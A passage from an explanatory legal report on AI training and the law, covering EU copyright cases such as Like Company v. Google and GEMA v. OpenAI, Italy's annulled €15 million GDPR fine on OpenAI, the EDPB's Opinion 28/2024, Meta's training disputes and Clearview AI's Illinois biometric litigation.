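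The administration also gave the courts its view. The Justice Department filed a brief for the United States that supports OpenAI on fair use, and it was among the 20 briefs that OpenAI quoted in October, according to Rijo. Ross had already cited a department statement to the Third Circuit while the judges were considering their decision, but it lost the appeal. Thomson Reuters had replied that the statement did not support a fair use defence, as Law360's *Thomson Reuters Says DOJ AI Stance Doesn't Back Ross* reported.

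No judge has to follow either the Office or the Justice Department on fair use. The Office has the stronger claim to expertise, since its staff work on copyright full time and wrote the report after studying more than 10,000 public comments. The Justice Department speaks for the government in court, but its brief is an advocate's argument, and Stein can give it as much or as little weight as he chooses, as with the other 55 briefs.

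## Chatbots and copyright in the European Union

EU law gives copyright owners exclusive rights and lists the uses that need no permission, rather than relying on a general fair use doctrine. One of the listed exceptions, for text and data mining, has become the main legal basis for training AI models in Europe. The EU adopted it in 2019, more than three years before ChatGPT came out, and judges and the European Commission are still working out how well it fits AI training.

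### The text and data mining exception

The exception for text and data mining is part of the Directive on Copyright in the Digital Single Market, which defines the practice as any automated technique for analysing digital text and data to generate information, such as patterns, trends and correlations. Medical researchers, for example, might run software over thousands of articles to look for links between drugs and side effects. The software has to copy the articles first, and without an exception each copy could need permission.

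Article 3 of the directive lets universities, libraries and similar bodies mine works for scientific research, and copyright owners cannot opt out. Article 4 lets anyone with lawful access to a work mine it for any purpose, including profit, unless the owner has expressly reserved the right to mine it. For material on the open internet, the reservation should be machine-readable so that crawlers, the programs that collect web pages, can detect it.

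Scholars have disagreed about whether Article 4 covers generative AI (Verfassungsblog, 2025). An exception for finding patterns in works is an odd basis for building a system that writes new ones. But in 2024 the AI Act required makers of general-purpose AI models to have a policy for respecting opt-outs under Article 4, which would make little sense if the exception did not cover training. According to Taylor Wessing's *AI and copyright litigation in the EU and the UK*, the issue comes up in nearly all EU cases on AI and copyright, and early decisions tend to read the exception broadly.

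Under the opt-out, a novelist who does nothing has in effect allowed companies to train on any lawfully accessible copy of her book, whereas in the United States a company that did so would have to defend itself if she sued. In *The Battle for Data*, a policy brief that Meta paid for, Biga (2026) supports the opt-out but argues that no rule can give developers the easiest access and owners the most income at the same time. Biga also thinks the opt-out can work only if owners have clear, standardised ways to opt out.

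The most common way to opt out of crawling is robots.txt, a file in which a website's operator lists the pages that crawlers should not visit. It suits newspapers, which control their own sites, but is much less useful to photographers whose pictures appear on a stock agency's site, because only the agency can edit the file.

### Like Company v. Google

Like Company runs free Hungarian web portals that earn money from advertising. In July 2023 one of them reported that a singer called Kozsó wanted to bring freshwater dolphins to an aquarium at Lake Balaton. Someone later asked Gemini, Google's chatbot, for a summary of the article. According to Rijo (2026), in *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways*, Gemini described a pool 25 metres long, 15 metres wide and 5 metres deep that would hold 1,000 cubic metres of water, and mentioned critics who feared for the dolphins. The article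 contained none of this. The figures are also inconsistent, since a pool of that size would hold 1,875 cubic metres.

Like Company sued Google in a regional court in Budapest over Gemini's use of its articles between June 2023 and May 2024. It relied on the right that the 2019 directive gives press publishers over the online use of their publications by commercial internet services, rather than on copyright in the articles. The right lasts two years after publication and does not cover links or very short extracts.

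The Hungarian judge paused the case and sent four questions to the EU's Court of Justice. Two were about whether Gemini's answers copied the publisher's articles or made them available to the public. The other two were about whether training involves reproducing the articles and, if so, whether Article 4 allows this. The last question was the one most lawyers cared about. Wolters Kluwer's *Do AI models dream of dolphins in lake Balaton?* called it "the billion-euro question" but described its connection to the facts as spurious at best.

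The *Comment of the European Copyright Society on the request for preliminary ruling*, written by academics, also warned the Court that a rash decision could push Europe towards an economy of licences, in which multinationals from outside Europe sell AI as a service and creators still have neither a real say nor a fair share of the money.

### The Advocate General's opinion

Advocate General Maciej Szpunar delivered his opinion on 3 November 2026. He advised the Court to refuse to answer the two questions about training because they were hypothetical, as Like Company had no evidence that Google had trained Gemini on its articles. In any case, he did not consider training to be an "online use" of a press publication, the only kind of use that the publishers' right covers.

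Szpunar (2026), in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, then gave his view on training anyway, to help the Court. He warned that some of his views on these matters were provisional and that he might refine them in future cases. He concluded that training involves acts of reproduction, but that the text and data mining exception generally permits them.

Cornelißen (2026), in *EuGH-Gutachten*, explains the limits Szpunar set. A company must not collect material from obviously illegal sources, such as pirate libraries, or get around technical protections, and it must respect opt-outs. Szpunar accepted both robots.txt and Google-Extended, a setting Google offers website operators, as valid ways to opt out. He thought even a reservation in a site's terms of use might count if current crawlers can reliably interpret it. His rule on illegal sources would be simpler than the American position,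 where judges disagree about pirated downloads.

Szpunar also had to apply the three-step test, which limits every copyright exception in EU law. An exception may cover only certain special cases, must not conflict with the normal exploitation of the work, and must not unreasonably harm the owner. He found that training passes the test, even though he accepted that a market for training licences already exists and that free training would reduce licensing revenue. In *Ross*, harm to a potential market for training data counted against the defendant.

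Szpunar regarded the questions about Gemini's answers as the real issue. Gemini can search the web while it responds to a user, which Google calls grounding. The software finds relevant pages and copies text from them into the model's input, and the model writes a reply based on that text. A chatbot can therefore discuss events that happened after its training, and an article can end up in an answer even if it was not used for training.

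The Advocate General considered grounding, in which a chatbot bases its answer on retrieved articles, to be an online use, so the publishers' right applies. According to the CJEU's *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), the Court's press release on the opinion, he thought that copying would infringe the right if the chatbot reached the article unlawfully, for example by getting round a paywall or a technical block, or if the answer recognisably reused the article's form of expression to the point that the reader no longer needed the original. Facts remain free to use, because the right protects the publisher's investment in the article and does not give it a monopoly on the news.

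A paraphrase can still infringe if it follows the article's way of telling the story closely enough. If a publisher's form of expression appears systematically in answers to questions about its articles, the chatbot generally also makes those articles available to the public, which is a separate infringement. Szpunar would hold the provider responsible when these uses are part of its business model or when it has not taken credible and effective measures against them.

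Like Company would probably lose under this test. Szpunar thought its one example did not appear to infringe, which is understandable because so much of the chatbot's answer had no basis in the article. An accurate summary that followed the article closely would have been riskier for Google. Publishers with better evidence could still benefit from the opinion, because they would not have to prove word-for-word copying.

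Google had also argued that publishers who leave their articles open to everyone implicitly agree to let chatbots use them. Szpunar rejected this because the same Google crawlers collect pages for the search engine and for Gemini, so a publisher that blocks them may lose its place in search results. Schrepel (2026), in *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes*, points out that Szpunar nevertheless believed publishers were in a strong bargaining position because chatbots need their news. Schrepel counted 34 statements about the market in the opinion, 18 of them without a source.

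Schrepel seems right that a small publisher has little to bargain with. If one lake news portal withdraws its articles, Gemini can probably find the same news elsewhere. Google-Extended helps a little because a site can use it without leaving the search results, but it does not require Google to pay publishers.

The opinion does not bind the judges, and AFP's *la justice européenne appelée à trancher sur les atteintes à la presse* (2026) reported that they would rule in about six months. They had not ruled by early December 2026. If they follow Szpunar's advice and decline to answer the questions about training, the judgment will leave the status of training under EU law formally open.

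### Whether a model contains copies

National courts have had to decide cases about AI training without waiting for the Court of Justice of the European Union. The most important one so far is *GEMA v. OpenAI*. GEMA, which collects royalties for composers, lyricists and music publishers in Germany, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine well-known German songs. ChatGPT had reproduced them, largely word for word, in response to simple prompts. OpenAI replied that its models do not store songs, but contain numerical settings that reflect what they learned from all their training data. It also argued that the person who typed the prompt was responsible for the output.

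The Munich I Regional Court ruled for GEMA against OpenAI on 11 November 2025. EU law gives authors control over reproduction "by any means and in any form", and the judges thought it made no difference that the model stored the lyrics only as probabilities, since a user could easily retrieve them. They therefore found two infringements, the memorisation of the lyrics in the model and their reproduction in the chatbot's answers. They held OpenAI, not its users, responsible for the answers.

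Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Munich court finds copyright infringement of song lyrics memorised by ChatGPT* explains that the court also decided that the text and data mining exception covered neither infringement. The court accepted that the exception applies to training in general, including the copies a company makes when assembling and converting its data. But keeping a whole song in a model goes beyond extracting information from it. Open Future's *GEMA v OpenAI* (2025) disagrees with commentators who read the judgment as a ban on training, because the court upheld the exception for any training that does not lead to memorisation.

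The Munich rule is hard to follow because a developer can't easily know in advance which works a model will memorise. Okoń, in *Memorization of Copyrighted Works by AI Models Under EU Law*, argues that the rule undermines the exception and that nobody can selectively remove a memorised text from a finished model. Okoń also expects the rule to favour closed models over open ones. This is probably because a company that runs its model on its own servers can filter the answers, while one that publishes the model for download also distributes any text it has memorised. Wyczik (2025), in *Lost in (incidental) memorization*, complained that the courts mistake training for copying.

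These are serious practical problems, but they don't show that the court was wrong about the lyrics. A compressed music file contains no sound either, only numbers from which software can rebuild the song, and everyone treats it as a copy. The comparison weakens when a user needs long, elaborate prompts to recover a text, or can recover only fragments. Okoń suggests that courts could limit when memorisation counts as infringement by adding further criteria, which seems more promising than deciding that a model can never contain a copy.

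A week before the Munich judgment, the High Court in London, which is outside the EU, held that the image generator Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy of its training pictures because it did not store them. In July 2026 GEMA won again in Munich, against Suno, which makes software that generates music. Rath (2026) reported in *Klage der Gema* that Suno must pay damages.

The Hamburg courts dealt with an earlier stage, the preparation of training data. LAION, a German non-profit association, published a free data set of almost six billion links to online images, each with a text description. Developers used it to train image generators. To build it, LAION downloaded images and had software check whether each one matched its description. The photographer Robert Kneschke sued over the download of one of his pictures.

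Hamburg's regional court ruled for LAION in September 2024 because the association was doing scientific research, so Article 3 applied and Kneschke could not opt out. The higher regional court upheld the result in December 2025 and also accepted the general exception. The agency that hosted the photograph had banned automated programs in its terms of use, in ordinary English. The appeal judges were not convinced that crawlers could have interpreted and followed such a sentence in 2021, when LAION downloaded the picture. Under Szpunar's similar approach to terms of use, the same sentence might be a valid opt-out today.

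The Munich court, the Hamburg appeal court and Szpunar therefore agree that the exception can cover copying for AI training. Only the Munich court ruled on whether a trained model contains copies, and it held that a model does when it has memorised lyrics that users can easily extract. The Hamburg judges did not need to decide this, because Kneschke's claim concerned a download for a data set, not a model. Szpunar discussed the trained model separately from copying before and during training, but only in the part of his opinion on issues he thought the Court should leave undecided. The Court's press release gives his general rule that training is permitted but does not mention memorisation.

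The Munich ruling leaves the question open elsewhere. The judges in Kneschke's further appeal could refer points of EU law to the Court of Justice, but a question about memorised copies would be hypothetical in that case, as the training questions were in *Like Company*. An appeal over GEMA's lyrics would be much better suited to that question.

### The Commission's route

The AI Act gives the Commission a different way to influence training. Companies that put general-purpose AI models on the EU market must adopt a policy for complying with copyright law, including opt-outs, and publish a summary of their training content. These duties began in August 2025 for new models, and a year later the Commission gained the power to fine companies for breaches.

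The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models to have a copyright policy, and the copyright chapter of the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI sets out what that policy should contain. The Code is voluntary, and companies can sign it to help show that they comply with the Act. Signatories promise not to circumvent paywalls and similar protections when they crawl the web for training data. They also agree to exclude websites that courts or public authorities have found to infringe copyright persistently and on a commercial scale. They must obey robots.txt and other suitable machine-readable signals, take reasonable steps to prevent infringing output, and give copyright owners a way to complain. OpenAI and Google signed the Code, and Meta refused.

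These promises address many of the same issues as the court cases but do not resolve the legal disputes. A company might obey every robots.txt file and still lose a lawsuit if a judge decided that a reservation of rights written in ordinary language was valid. It might also filter song lyrics out of its chatbot's answers, as the Code encourages, and still have an unlawful copy inside its model under the Munich ruling. The Code leaves the interpretation of copyright law to the courts.

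The Commission published its template for the training summaries in July 2025. A company must describe the types of data it used and their approximate size, name the main public data sets, and explain how it collected material from the web. It must also list the domain names from which it took the most content, generally the top 10 per cent, though smaller companies can list fewer. The template does not require a list of individual works.

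Szpunar pointed to these summaries when he considered how copyright owners could check whether companies respect their opt-outs. The summaries should help large newspapers, whose sites are likely to be listed. A local news portal could easily fall outside the top 10 per cent, so they might not have helped Like Company, whose case on training failed for lack of evidence. A listed domain shows only that a company collected something from the site, so an owner might still need a court to find out whether the company took a particular article.

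Unlike a court, the European Commission can require information from every company that sells a model in the EU before anyone sues. Its powers also cover models trained outside the EU, because the AI Act expects companies to have a copyright policy wherever they train their models. Copyright applies country by country, so training abroad is difficult to challenge in a European court. According to Conventus Law, in a ruling on one of GEMA's claims, the memorisation claim did not extend to the preparatory copies, which had been made in the United States.

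The Commission's staff do not check training data work by work. They cannot order a company to pay a songwriter damages or give a binding answer on whether a model contains copies. Only courts can do these things, and only the Court of Justice can settle the question of copies for the whole EU.

The Code and the template do little about grounding because both mainly concern training. OpenAI, Google and Microsoft plan to respect a new common robots.txt signal against AI training, but Cornelißen notes that it will not cover live retrieval. Publishers who object to chatbots summarising the news must therefore rely on technical blocks, the Court's eventual judgment in *Like Company*, or competition law. According to Schrepel, the Commission opened a competition investigation into Google's use of publishers' content eleven months before Szpunar's opinion. That investigation could address the link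 between search and AI that makes it hard for publishers to refuse such use.

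## Italy's fine on ChatGPT and European privacy law

The web pages that AI companies copy are also full of information about people, such as their names, jobs, illnesses and arguments on forums. The GDPR treats all of this as personal data, even when people have posted it publicly themselves, and a company may use it only if it has one of the six legal bases listed in the regulation. Data protection authorities enforce these rules, so an agency rather than a court took the first major action against a chatbot under European privacy law. That agency was Italy's Garante per la protezione dei dati personali (the Garante).

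### The emergency order

On 20 March 2023, a software bug showed some ChatGPT users the titles of other people's conversations. According to Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024), the decision that later imposed the fine, the bug may also have exposed subscribers' names, email addresses and the last four digits of their payment cards. OpenAI fixed the bug the same day and wrote to everyone it might have affected, including 440 people in Italy.

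The Garante used the incident to examine the whole service. On 30 March its president issued an emergency order that temporarily barred OpenAI from processing the data of people in Italy, and OpenAI closed ChatGPT to Italian users. The order listed four concerns. OpenAI had not properly informed its users, or the people whose data it had collected, about what it was doing with the data. It seemed to have no legal basis for training on their data. ChatGPT sometimes gave false information about people. And nothing stopped children under 13, OpenAI's own minimum age, from signing up.

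On 11 April the Garante agreed to suspend the order if OpenAI met nine conditions, seven of them by the end of the month. OpenAI had to explain its training publicly, let people object to it, and correct or erase false statements about them. It also had to ask users their age and use either consent or legitimate interest, not its contract with users, as the legal basis for training on their conversations.

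OpenAI reported on 28 April that it had met the seven conditions, and ChatGPT returned to Italy. OpenAI published a privacy notice about training, gave people across Europe a form to object to the use of their data or ask for its deletion, and let users keep their conversations out of training. New users had to enter a date of birth. OpenAI had more trouble correcting false statements, because nobody can simply edit a fact inside a language model. It later told the Garante that when it could not correct an error, it kept the person's information out of ChatGPT's answers.

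The Garante obtained all this in about four weeks, without a fine or a court ruling. The Cross-Border Data Forum commentary *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) credits the order with concrete changes to a product that hundreds of millions of people use, though it is otherwise critical of the regulators' record.

The remaining conditions took longer to meet. OpenAI eventually hired Yoti, which can estimate a user's age from a selfie, to check ages in Italy. The Garante had also demanded an information campaign on radio and television, in newspapers and online, with content agreed in advance. OpenAI's chief technology officer gave an interview to *La Repubblica*, and the company bought space in two newspapers, without consulting the Garante. The Garante objected strongly, and the campaign became one of the grounds for the fine.

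### The €15 million fine

The Garante brought formal charges in January 2024, adopted its decision on 2 November and announced it on 20 December. It ordered OpenAI to pay €15 million and run a six-month information campaign. This was the first fine on a generative AI developer under the EU's data protection rules, according to *OpenAI sees Italian court overturn €15m GDPR decision* (Newman, 2026).

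The Garante found that OpenAI had not reported the March 2023 breach to it, had not identified a legal basis for training before the training started, had given people too little information, had no system for checking ages, and had not run the campaign ordered in 2023.

On training, the Garante found only that OpenAI could not prove it had chosen any legal basis before it launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. OpenAI and its outside lawyers began to document one on 11 January 2023 and finished a first draft on 24 February. The company argued that it had released ChatGPT as a free research preview and came under the GDPR only once people in the EU took it up as a service. The Garante replied that a company must settle its legal basis before it starts processing data. Other developers could learn from the decision that they should document a legal basis before launch, but not whether legitimate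 interest would suffice.

OpenAI reported the breach to Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) on 23 March 2023, because it was about to open a subsidiary in Dublin. It assumed that the DPC would tell the other regulators. It incorporated OpenAI Ireland the next day. The Garante thought OpenAI should have notified it separately, because the company had no establishment in the EU when the breach happened.

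OpenAI challenged the decision in the Court of Rome. Filing the challenge automatically suspended the order to run a campaign. On 21 March 2025 the court also suspended the fine, provided that OpenAI supplied a guarantee from a bank or insurer for the full amount. On 18 March 2026 Judge Damiana Colla annulled the whole decision, but her full reasoning became public only in late May.

### The reasoning of the Court of Rome

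OpenAI made ten arguments, and the first was that under the one-stop shop only Ireland could impose the fine. OpenAI had no establishment in the EU when it launched ChatGPT, and so no lead authority, so every national authority could act for its own residents. In Tribunale di Roma (2026), Colla accepted that the Garante had lawfully opened its case in January 2024. But on 15 February 2024, less than three weeks after the charges, the Irish DPC formally recognised OpenAI Ireland as the company's EU establishment.

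The GDPR does not specify what happens to a case when a company gains an EU establishment partway through. Colla relied on a 2019 opinion of the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities to keep their decisions consistent. She treated the opinion as an authoritative guide, though it is not binding legislation. Under it, if a company sets up in the EU while an authority is investigating it, the case moves to the authority of the country it has chosen, unless the first authority has already adopted a final decision. The Garante had not yet done so in February 2024, so Colla ruled that it should have sent the file to Dublin.

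The Garante had sent Ireland the breaches that were still continuing and kept those that were already over. It relied on a passage in the opinion that described the Board's questions as "mainly" about continuing breaches. Colla took "mainly" as proof that the Board had not meant to exclude completed breaches. She also thought the distinction would be unworkable, because a judge would have to examine what kind of breach had occurred to decide whether the authority was entitled to examine it, and several authorities might end up with parts of the same case.

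The Garante also argued that an authority should apply the law in force when the breach occurred. Colla answered that the law had been the same throughout, and only the facts had changed. She then considered the exceptions that let a national authority act in place of the lead authority, which cover purely local cases, urgent measures and cases the lead authority declines to handle. None applied. Other European authorities with open ChatGPT cases had already passed theirs to Ireland.

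The first argument was enough to annul the decision, so Colla did not consider the other nine. She did not rule on whether OpenAI had trained ChatGPT lawfully or whether the fine was too high. Each side had to pay its own legal costs because the questions were new.

The Garante could challenge the annulment only before the Court of Cassation, Italy's highest civil court, and only on points of law. Such a review can take more than two years. In June 2026 the court heard a challenge to a Milan judgment of December 2023 about another of the Garante's fines (Corte di Cassazione, 2026). No appeal in OpenAI's case had come to light by late November 2026, and the timeline in Digital Policy Alert's *Italian court cancelled EUR 15 million Italian Data Protection Authority fine* (2026) still ended with the annulment. The usual deadline of six months, plus a month for the courts' summer break, has probably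 passed. But Garante Privacy describes its removal of the decision from its website as temporary, so an unannounced appeal remains possible.

About six days before the Rome judgment, a court in Luxembourg annulled a much larger GDPR fine of €746 million against Amazon. The court largely upheld the regulator's findings but faulted the regulator for not assessing whether Amazon had been negligent. According to PPC Land (2026), a marketing news site, courts have annulled, or companies are contesting, about €2.8 billion of the €7.1 billion in GDPR fines announced since 2018. Companies therefore have good reason to wait for the courts before treating a fine as a statement of the law.

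### Can a company escape its regulator by moving?

In *Establish, Then Escape?* (2026), Theodore Christakis, a law professor in Grenoble, and Giulio Monga, an Italian privacy lawyer, set out the main criticism of the judgment. They accept that Colla explained how the Garante lost the case, but say Colla did not explain how Ireland gained it. A lead authority gets its power from the company's establishment in its country, and OpenAI had no establishment in Ireland when it launched ChatGPT. OpenAI had to report the data breach by 23 March 2023, for example, a day before OpenAI Ireland legally existed. Christakis and Monga argue that if the DPC cannot act on conduct that was already over, no authority can.

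Some worry that other companies could deliberately escape fines in the same way. About a dozen European authorities are investigating DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company with no EU establishment. Under the Rome judgment, DeepSeek could open an office in one member state, get it recognised a month before the first fine, and so end every pending case. The law firm ADVANT Nctm, in *Why Did the Court of Rome Annul the Data Protection Authority's Order* (2026), advises companies that their choice of country is "a strategic lever for risk management".

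The reply is that the GDPR was built to work this way. EU lawmakers wanted a company with users all over Europe to deal with one lead authority instead of receiving conflicting orders from dozens. The Board chose the date of the final decision as the cut-off because anyone can check it, and to reduce the risk that two authorities, or none, would claim the same case. The other authorities can still object to the lead authority's draft decision and take the dispute to the Board. After they objected to Ireland's draft on WhatsApp, the Board made the DPC raise its fine, which came to €225 million in 2021.

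OpenAI is a poor example of a company moving to escape a regulator, because it incorporated its Irish subsidiary six days before the Garante's emergency order and told the Garante that it had been planning the subsidiary before the breach. Colla made no finding about its motives. But the critics' legal point is serious. The Board's rule prevents gaps in enforcement only if the new lead authority can act on conduct from before it took that role, and the judgment rests on the assumption that it can, without explaining why. ADVANT Nctm expects the DPC to deal with the allegations. According to Cross-Border Data Forum, no authority except the Garante had published a final decision on ChatGPT's launch by March 2026.

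Christakis and Monga suggest that the Court of Justice should settle the question in a preliminary ruling. Colla did not refer it, and she probably had no duty to, since the Court of Cassation could review her judgment. If the DPC fines OpenAI for what it did in 2022, the company could raise the same question in the Irish courts.

Part of the concern about moving is about Ireland, where many large American technology companies have their main EU establishment. The privacy group noyb complains that Ireland's Data Protection Commission has collected only 0.6 per cent of the fines it has imposed on them. Much of that money is under appeal, so the low figure is due at least as much to slow courts as to a lenient regulator.

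National authorities can still act alone in some cases. The GDPR lets them take urgent measures for up to three months even when another country's authority has the lead, so the Garante could perhaps still issue an order like the one of March 2023. Any national authority can also act against companies that are not established in the EU, as the American face-search company Clearview AI has found. In July 2026 the Garante fined Character Technologies, the American company behind the chatbot service Character.AI, €158,000 for failings that included appointing an EU representative late, according to Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *AI*.

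### Legitimate interest and Opinion 28/2024

Companies that train on web data nearly always rely on legitimate interest, because they cannot practically ask everyone for consent. OpenAI told the Garante that more than 99 per cent of the data in its first training stage came from public sources such as Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages. It also said it could not remove all personal information in advance, because its models needed some to learn how language works.

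Under the GDPR, a company can rely on legitimate interest to process personal data if it meets three conditions. It must have a lawful interest and need the data to pursue it, and the interests and rights of the people concerned must not outweigh its own. The third condition leaves a lot to judgment, so regulators might weigh the same facts differently. In September 2024, Ireland's Data Protection Commission asked the European Data Protection Board for a common view, and the Board adopted Opinion 28/2024 that December.

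The Board accepted that legitimate interest can be a legal basis for both developing and using AI models, subject to conditions. The company must describe its interest precisely, and the interest must be real, not speculative, such as developing a conversational assistant or a system to detect fraud. The use of personal data must also be necessary, which depends on whether the company could reach the same goal with less of it or none. In balancing the company's interest against those of the people whose data it uses, the Board considers what those people could reasonably expect. That depends on whether they posted the data publicly, where the company found it and whether they know it is online. A company can improve its position by removing identifying details, leaving out certain websites, giving people an easy way to object before training begins, and filtering the model's answers.

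The opinion also covers whether a trained model still contains personal data, a question similar to the one about song lyrics that the Munich court decided in *GEMA v. OpenAI*. The Board rejected the idea that a model is always anonymous because it consists only of numbers. To treat a model as anonymous, a developer has to show that the chance of extracting someone's data from it, on purpose or by accident, is insignificant. According to DLA Piper (2026), the French authority, the CNIL, considers this analysis compulsory for anyone who trains a model on personal data, whatever the result.

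On the last question, the Board thought that training a model unlawfully could make later use of it unlawful too, unless the developer had since made the model truly anonymous. A company that builds on someone else's model should therefore check how its supplier trained it. The Board noted that authorities can order a developer to erase the data set or even the model.

The opinion was the first common European position on these questions, but it did not approve or reject any particular company's training. National authorities must assess each case themselves and are expected to follow the Board's reasoning, though courts may disagree with it.

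### Meta, the Irish regulator and the Cologne court

The DPC had asked for the opinion because Meta, whose main EU establishment is in Dublin, planned in 2024 to train its language models on the public posts of adults on Facebook and Instagram in Europe. That June, after talks with the DPC, Meta agreed to pause. During the pause, it gave users clearer notice, made it easier to object, removed identifying details from the data and added filters to its models' output. It began training in May 2025.

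The DPC used its powers more forcefully against X, the social network. In August 2024 it asked the Irish High Court for an urgent order to stop X from using Europeans' public posts to train the chatbot Grok. X gave a permanent undertaking about the disputed data, and the case ended in September.

The DPC did not issue a formal decision in either case on whether training on public posts is lawful. In May 2025 it said that Meta had acted on its recommendations, and it asked the company to report that autumn on how well its safeguards were working. This informal supervision is quick and can improve a product before its release, but it left other companies without a ruling to rely on and the other European authorities without a draft decision to object to.

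The consumer association of North Rhine-Westphalia, a German state, applied to the Higher Regional Court in Cologne for a preliminary injunction to stop Meta's planned training before it started on 27 May 2025. The court refused on 23 May. After a provisional review, it found that Meta could rely on legitimate interest and that no other method would be as effective but less intrusive.

In balancing the interests, the judges gave weight to several features of Meta's plan. Meta would use only posts that were already public and that search engines could find, and it would remove names, email addresses and similar identifiers. Users had received notice, and they could object or make their posts private. Most of these features are on the Board's list of relevant factors, and the DPC had already pressed Meta on them. The court also rejected the association's argument that Meta was violating the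 Digital Markets Act, the EU's law on large online platforms, by combining data from two of its platforms.

The judges had more difficulty with sensitive data, such as information about health or religion. The GDPR generally bans its use, except for information that people have clearly made public themselves. That exception does not cover a user's post about a friend's illness. The judges decided that in such cases the ban takes effect only when the friend asks Meta to remove the information. This is probably the weakest part of the ruling, because the friend may never find out about the post, let alone that Meta has trained on it.

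The Cologne ruling was final on the injunction, but it did not follow a full trial and does not bind other courts. It still led Hamburg's data protection authority to drop its own urgent proceedings against Meta within days of the ruling, in favour of a common European approach. The authority had begun those proceedings under the exception to the one-stop shop.

### The Commission's proposal

On 19 November 2025, the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus, which *Diritto e nuove tecnologie* (Orlando and Mauro, 2025) includes in its survey of new digital law. One new article would confirm that companies can rely on legitimate interest to develop and operate AI systems. They would still have to weigh people's interests against their own, and they could not use this basis where another law requires consent. Another change would allow some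 sensitive data to remain in training sets if a company had tried to avoid collecting it and could not remove it without disproportionate effort.

The Commission's package would also narrow the definition of personal data, which could put some training data outside the GDPR's scope. The changes were still a proposal in June 2026, when PPC Land described them alongside the Rome judgment.

For most developers, the new article would confirm what the Board and the Cologne judges have already accepted. In practice, individuals would gain an unconditional right to object to training. At present, a company can refuse an objection if it shows compelling reasons to keep using the data.

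## Clearview AI and face-recognition law

Unlike OpenAI, Clearview AI, a small New York company that sells face recognition to police, has ignored nearly every European authority that fined it. In the United States, it gave up its private customers after private plaintiffs sued it under an Illinois privacy law.

Clearview's software searches public websites, including social networks, and copies any photograph that contains a face, along with the address of the page. An algorithm turns each face into a vector, a list of numbers that describes its features. When a customer uploads a picture of an unknown person, the software returns pictures with similar vectors, along with links to the pages where they appeared. According to the Seventh Circuit's *In re Clearview AI, Inc. Consumer Privacy Litigation* (2026), a search can reveal a person's identity, relationships, and political and religious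 affiliations. The company was little known until The New York Times exposed it in January 2020.

### The Illinois biometric statute

Illinois passed its Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA) in 2008, after a payments firm that held shoppers' fingerprints went bankrupt. The act requires private companies to tell people in writing before collecting their fingerprints, voiceprints or scans of their face geometry, explain why and for how long, and get their written consent. It bars companies from selling the data, and it exempts government agencies and contractors working for them.

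Under Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act, anyone whose biometric data a company mishandles can sue. Damages are $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for a reckless or intentional one, plus lawyers' fees, and judges can also issue injunctions. In 2019 the Illinois Supreme Court held that plaintiffs do not have to show any harm beyond the violation itself. Texas passed a similar law in 2009 but let only its attorney general enforce it, and none sued under it until 2022.

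Potential damages grew in 2023, when the Illinois Supreme Court held that a company violates the act every time it scans the same person. The defendant, the restaurant chain White Castle, estimated that it could owe more than $17 billion for scanning its employees' fingerprints. Illinois legislators amended the act in 2024 to allow one award per person. In April 2026 the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Illinois and two neighbouring states, applied the amendment to older cases. Sidley's *Seventh Circuit Limits Potential Damages Under BIPA, Holds 2024 Amendment Applies Retroactively* (2026) warns that large classes can still produce substantial damages. At the lower rate, 100,000 people could claim $100 million.

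### The ACLU settlement

The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) sued Clearview in an Illinois state court in May 2020. Clearview argued that the First Amendment's free speech protections covered its business. The judge disagreed and let the case continue, according to the ACLU's *Illinois Court Rejects Clearview’s Attempt to Halt Lawsuit Against Privacy-Destroying Surveillance*.

The two sides settled in May 2022. Clearview accepted a permanent, nationwide injunction barring it from giving most businesses and other private parties access to its database, paid or free. It also agreed not to sell access to anyone in Illinois, including the police, for five years, and to let Illinois residents opt out of its search results. JURIST's *Clearview AI settles lawsuit over facial recognition privacy* (2022) reported that the company still denied all the claims.

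The ACLU might have won less at trial. The Seventh Circuit later noted that BIPA could not have supported a nationwide injunction in the class action against Clearview, because only Illinois residents had claims under the statute. By negotiating, the ACLU used one state's statute to limit Clearview's sales across the country, although no court had decided whether the company had broken the law.

Clearview played down the effect, pointing out in a press release (reposted by Jotup as *Clearview AI Settles ACLU Illinois Lawsuit Confirming Continuity of Business*) that the settlement did not change the company's current business of selling searches to government agencies.

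### A settlement paid in equity

Other plaintiffs wanted damages. A panel of federal judges sent eleven of their suits to Judge Sharon Johnson Coleman in Chicago, where the plaintiffs sought to represent everyone in the United States whose face was in the database. Illinois residents had the strongest claims. Residents of California, New York and Virginia relied on state laws that did not specifically cover biometric data. Everyone else could claim little more than unjust enrichment, meaning that the company had profited unfairly at their expense.

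Wayne Andersen, the retired judge who mediated the talks, said Clearview could not pay even a judgment in the tens of millions of dollars. According to a court memo quoted in Biometric Update's *US biometric data privacy lawsuit against Clearview concludes after 5 years*, the company depended on investors and government contracts, and this money had "dried up during the litigation". If Clearview went bankrupt, other creditors would be paid before the class.

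The lawyers therefore agreed on a share in the company's value. If Clearview listed its shares, merged or was sold, the class would receive the equivalent of a 23 per cent stake, which later investment could dilute. A court-appointed settlement master could instead sell the class's interest, or demand 17 per cent of Clearview's revenue since the judge's final approval, if he did so by 30 September 2027. Clearview's valuation in January 2024 was about $225 million, which made the stake worth about $51.75 million. Each Illinois resident would receive ten shares of the fund, each resident of the other three states five, and everyone else in the class one.

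Judge Coleman approved the Clearview settlement on 20 March 2025. Class settlements normally pay a fixed sum, such as the $650 million Facebook paid over its own face scans. Under this one, the people whose faces were in the database would get more money if Clearview sold more searches.

Robert Weissman and Rick Claypool, who belonged to the group with one share each, objected through Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy organisation. They argued that the deal made class members endorse the activity they had complained about, and might give them nothing in return for their claims. The attorneys general of 24 states and the District of Columbia supported them on appeal, according to Biometric Update's *No end in sight for Clearview’s US biometric data privacy lawsuits*. Bloomberg Law's *Clearview AI Biometric Deal Faces Renewed Pushback From States* (2025) reported that the states considered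 any deal without an injunction inherently unfair and wanted at least a nationwide opt-out.

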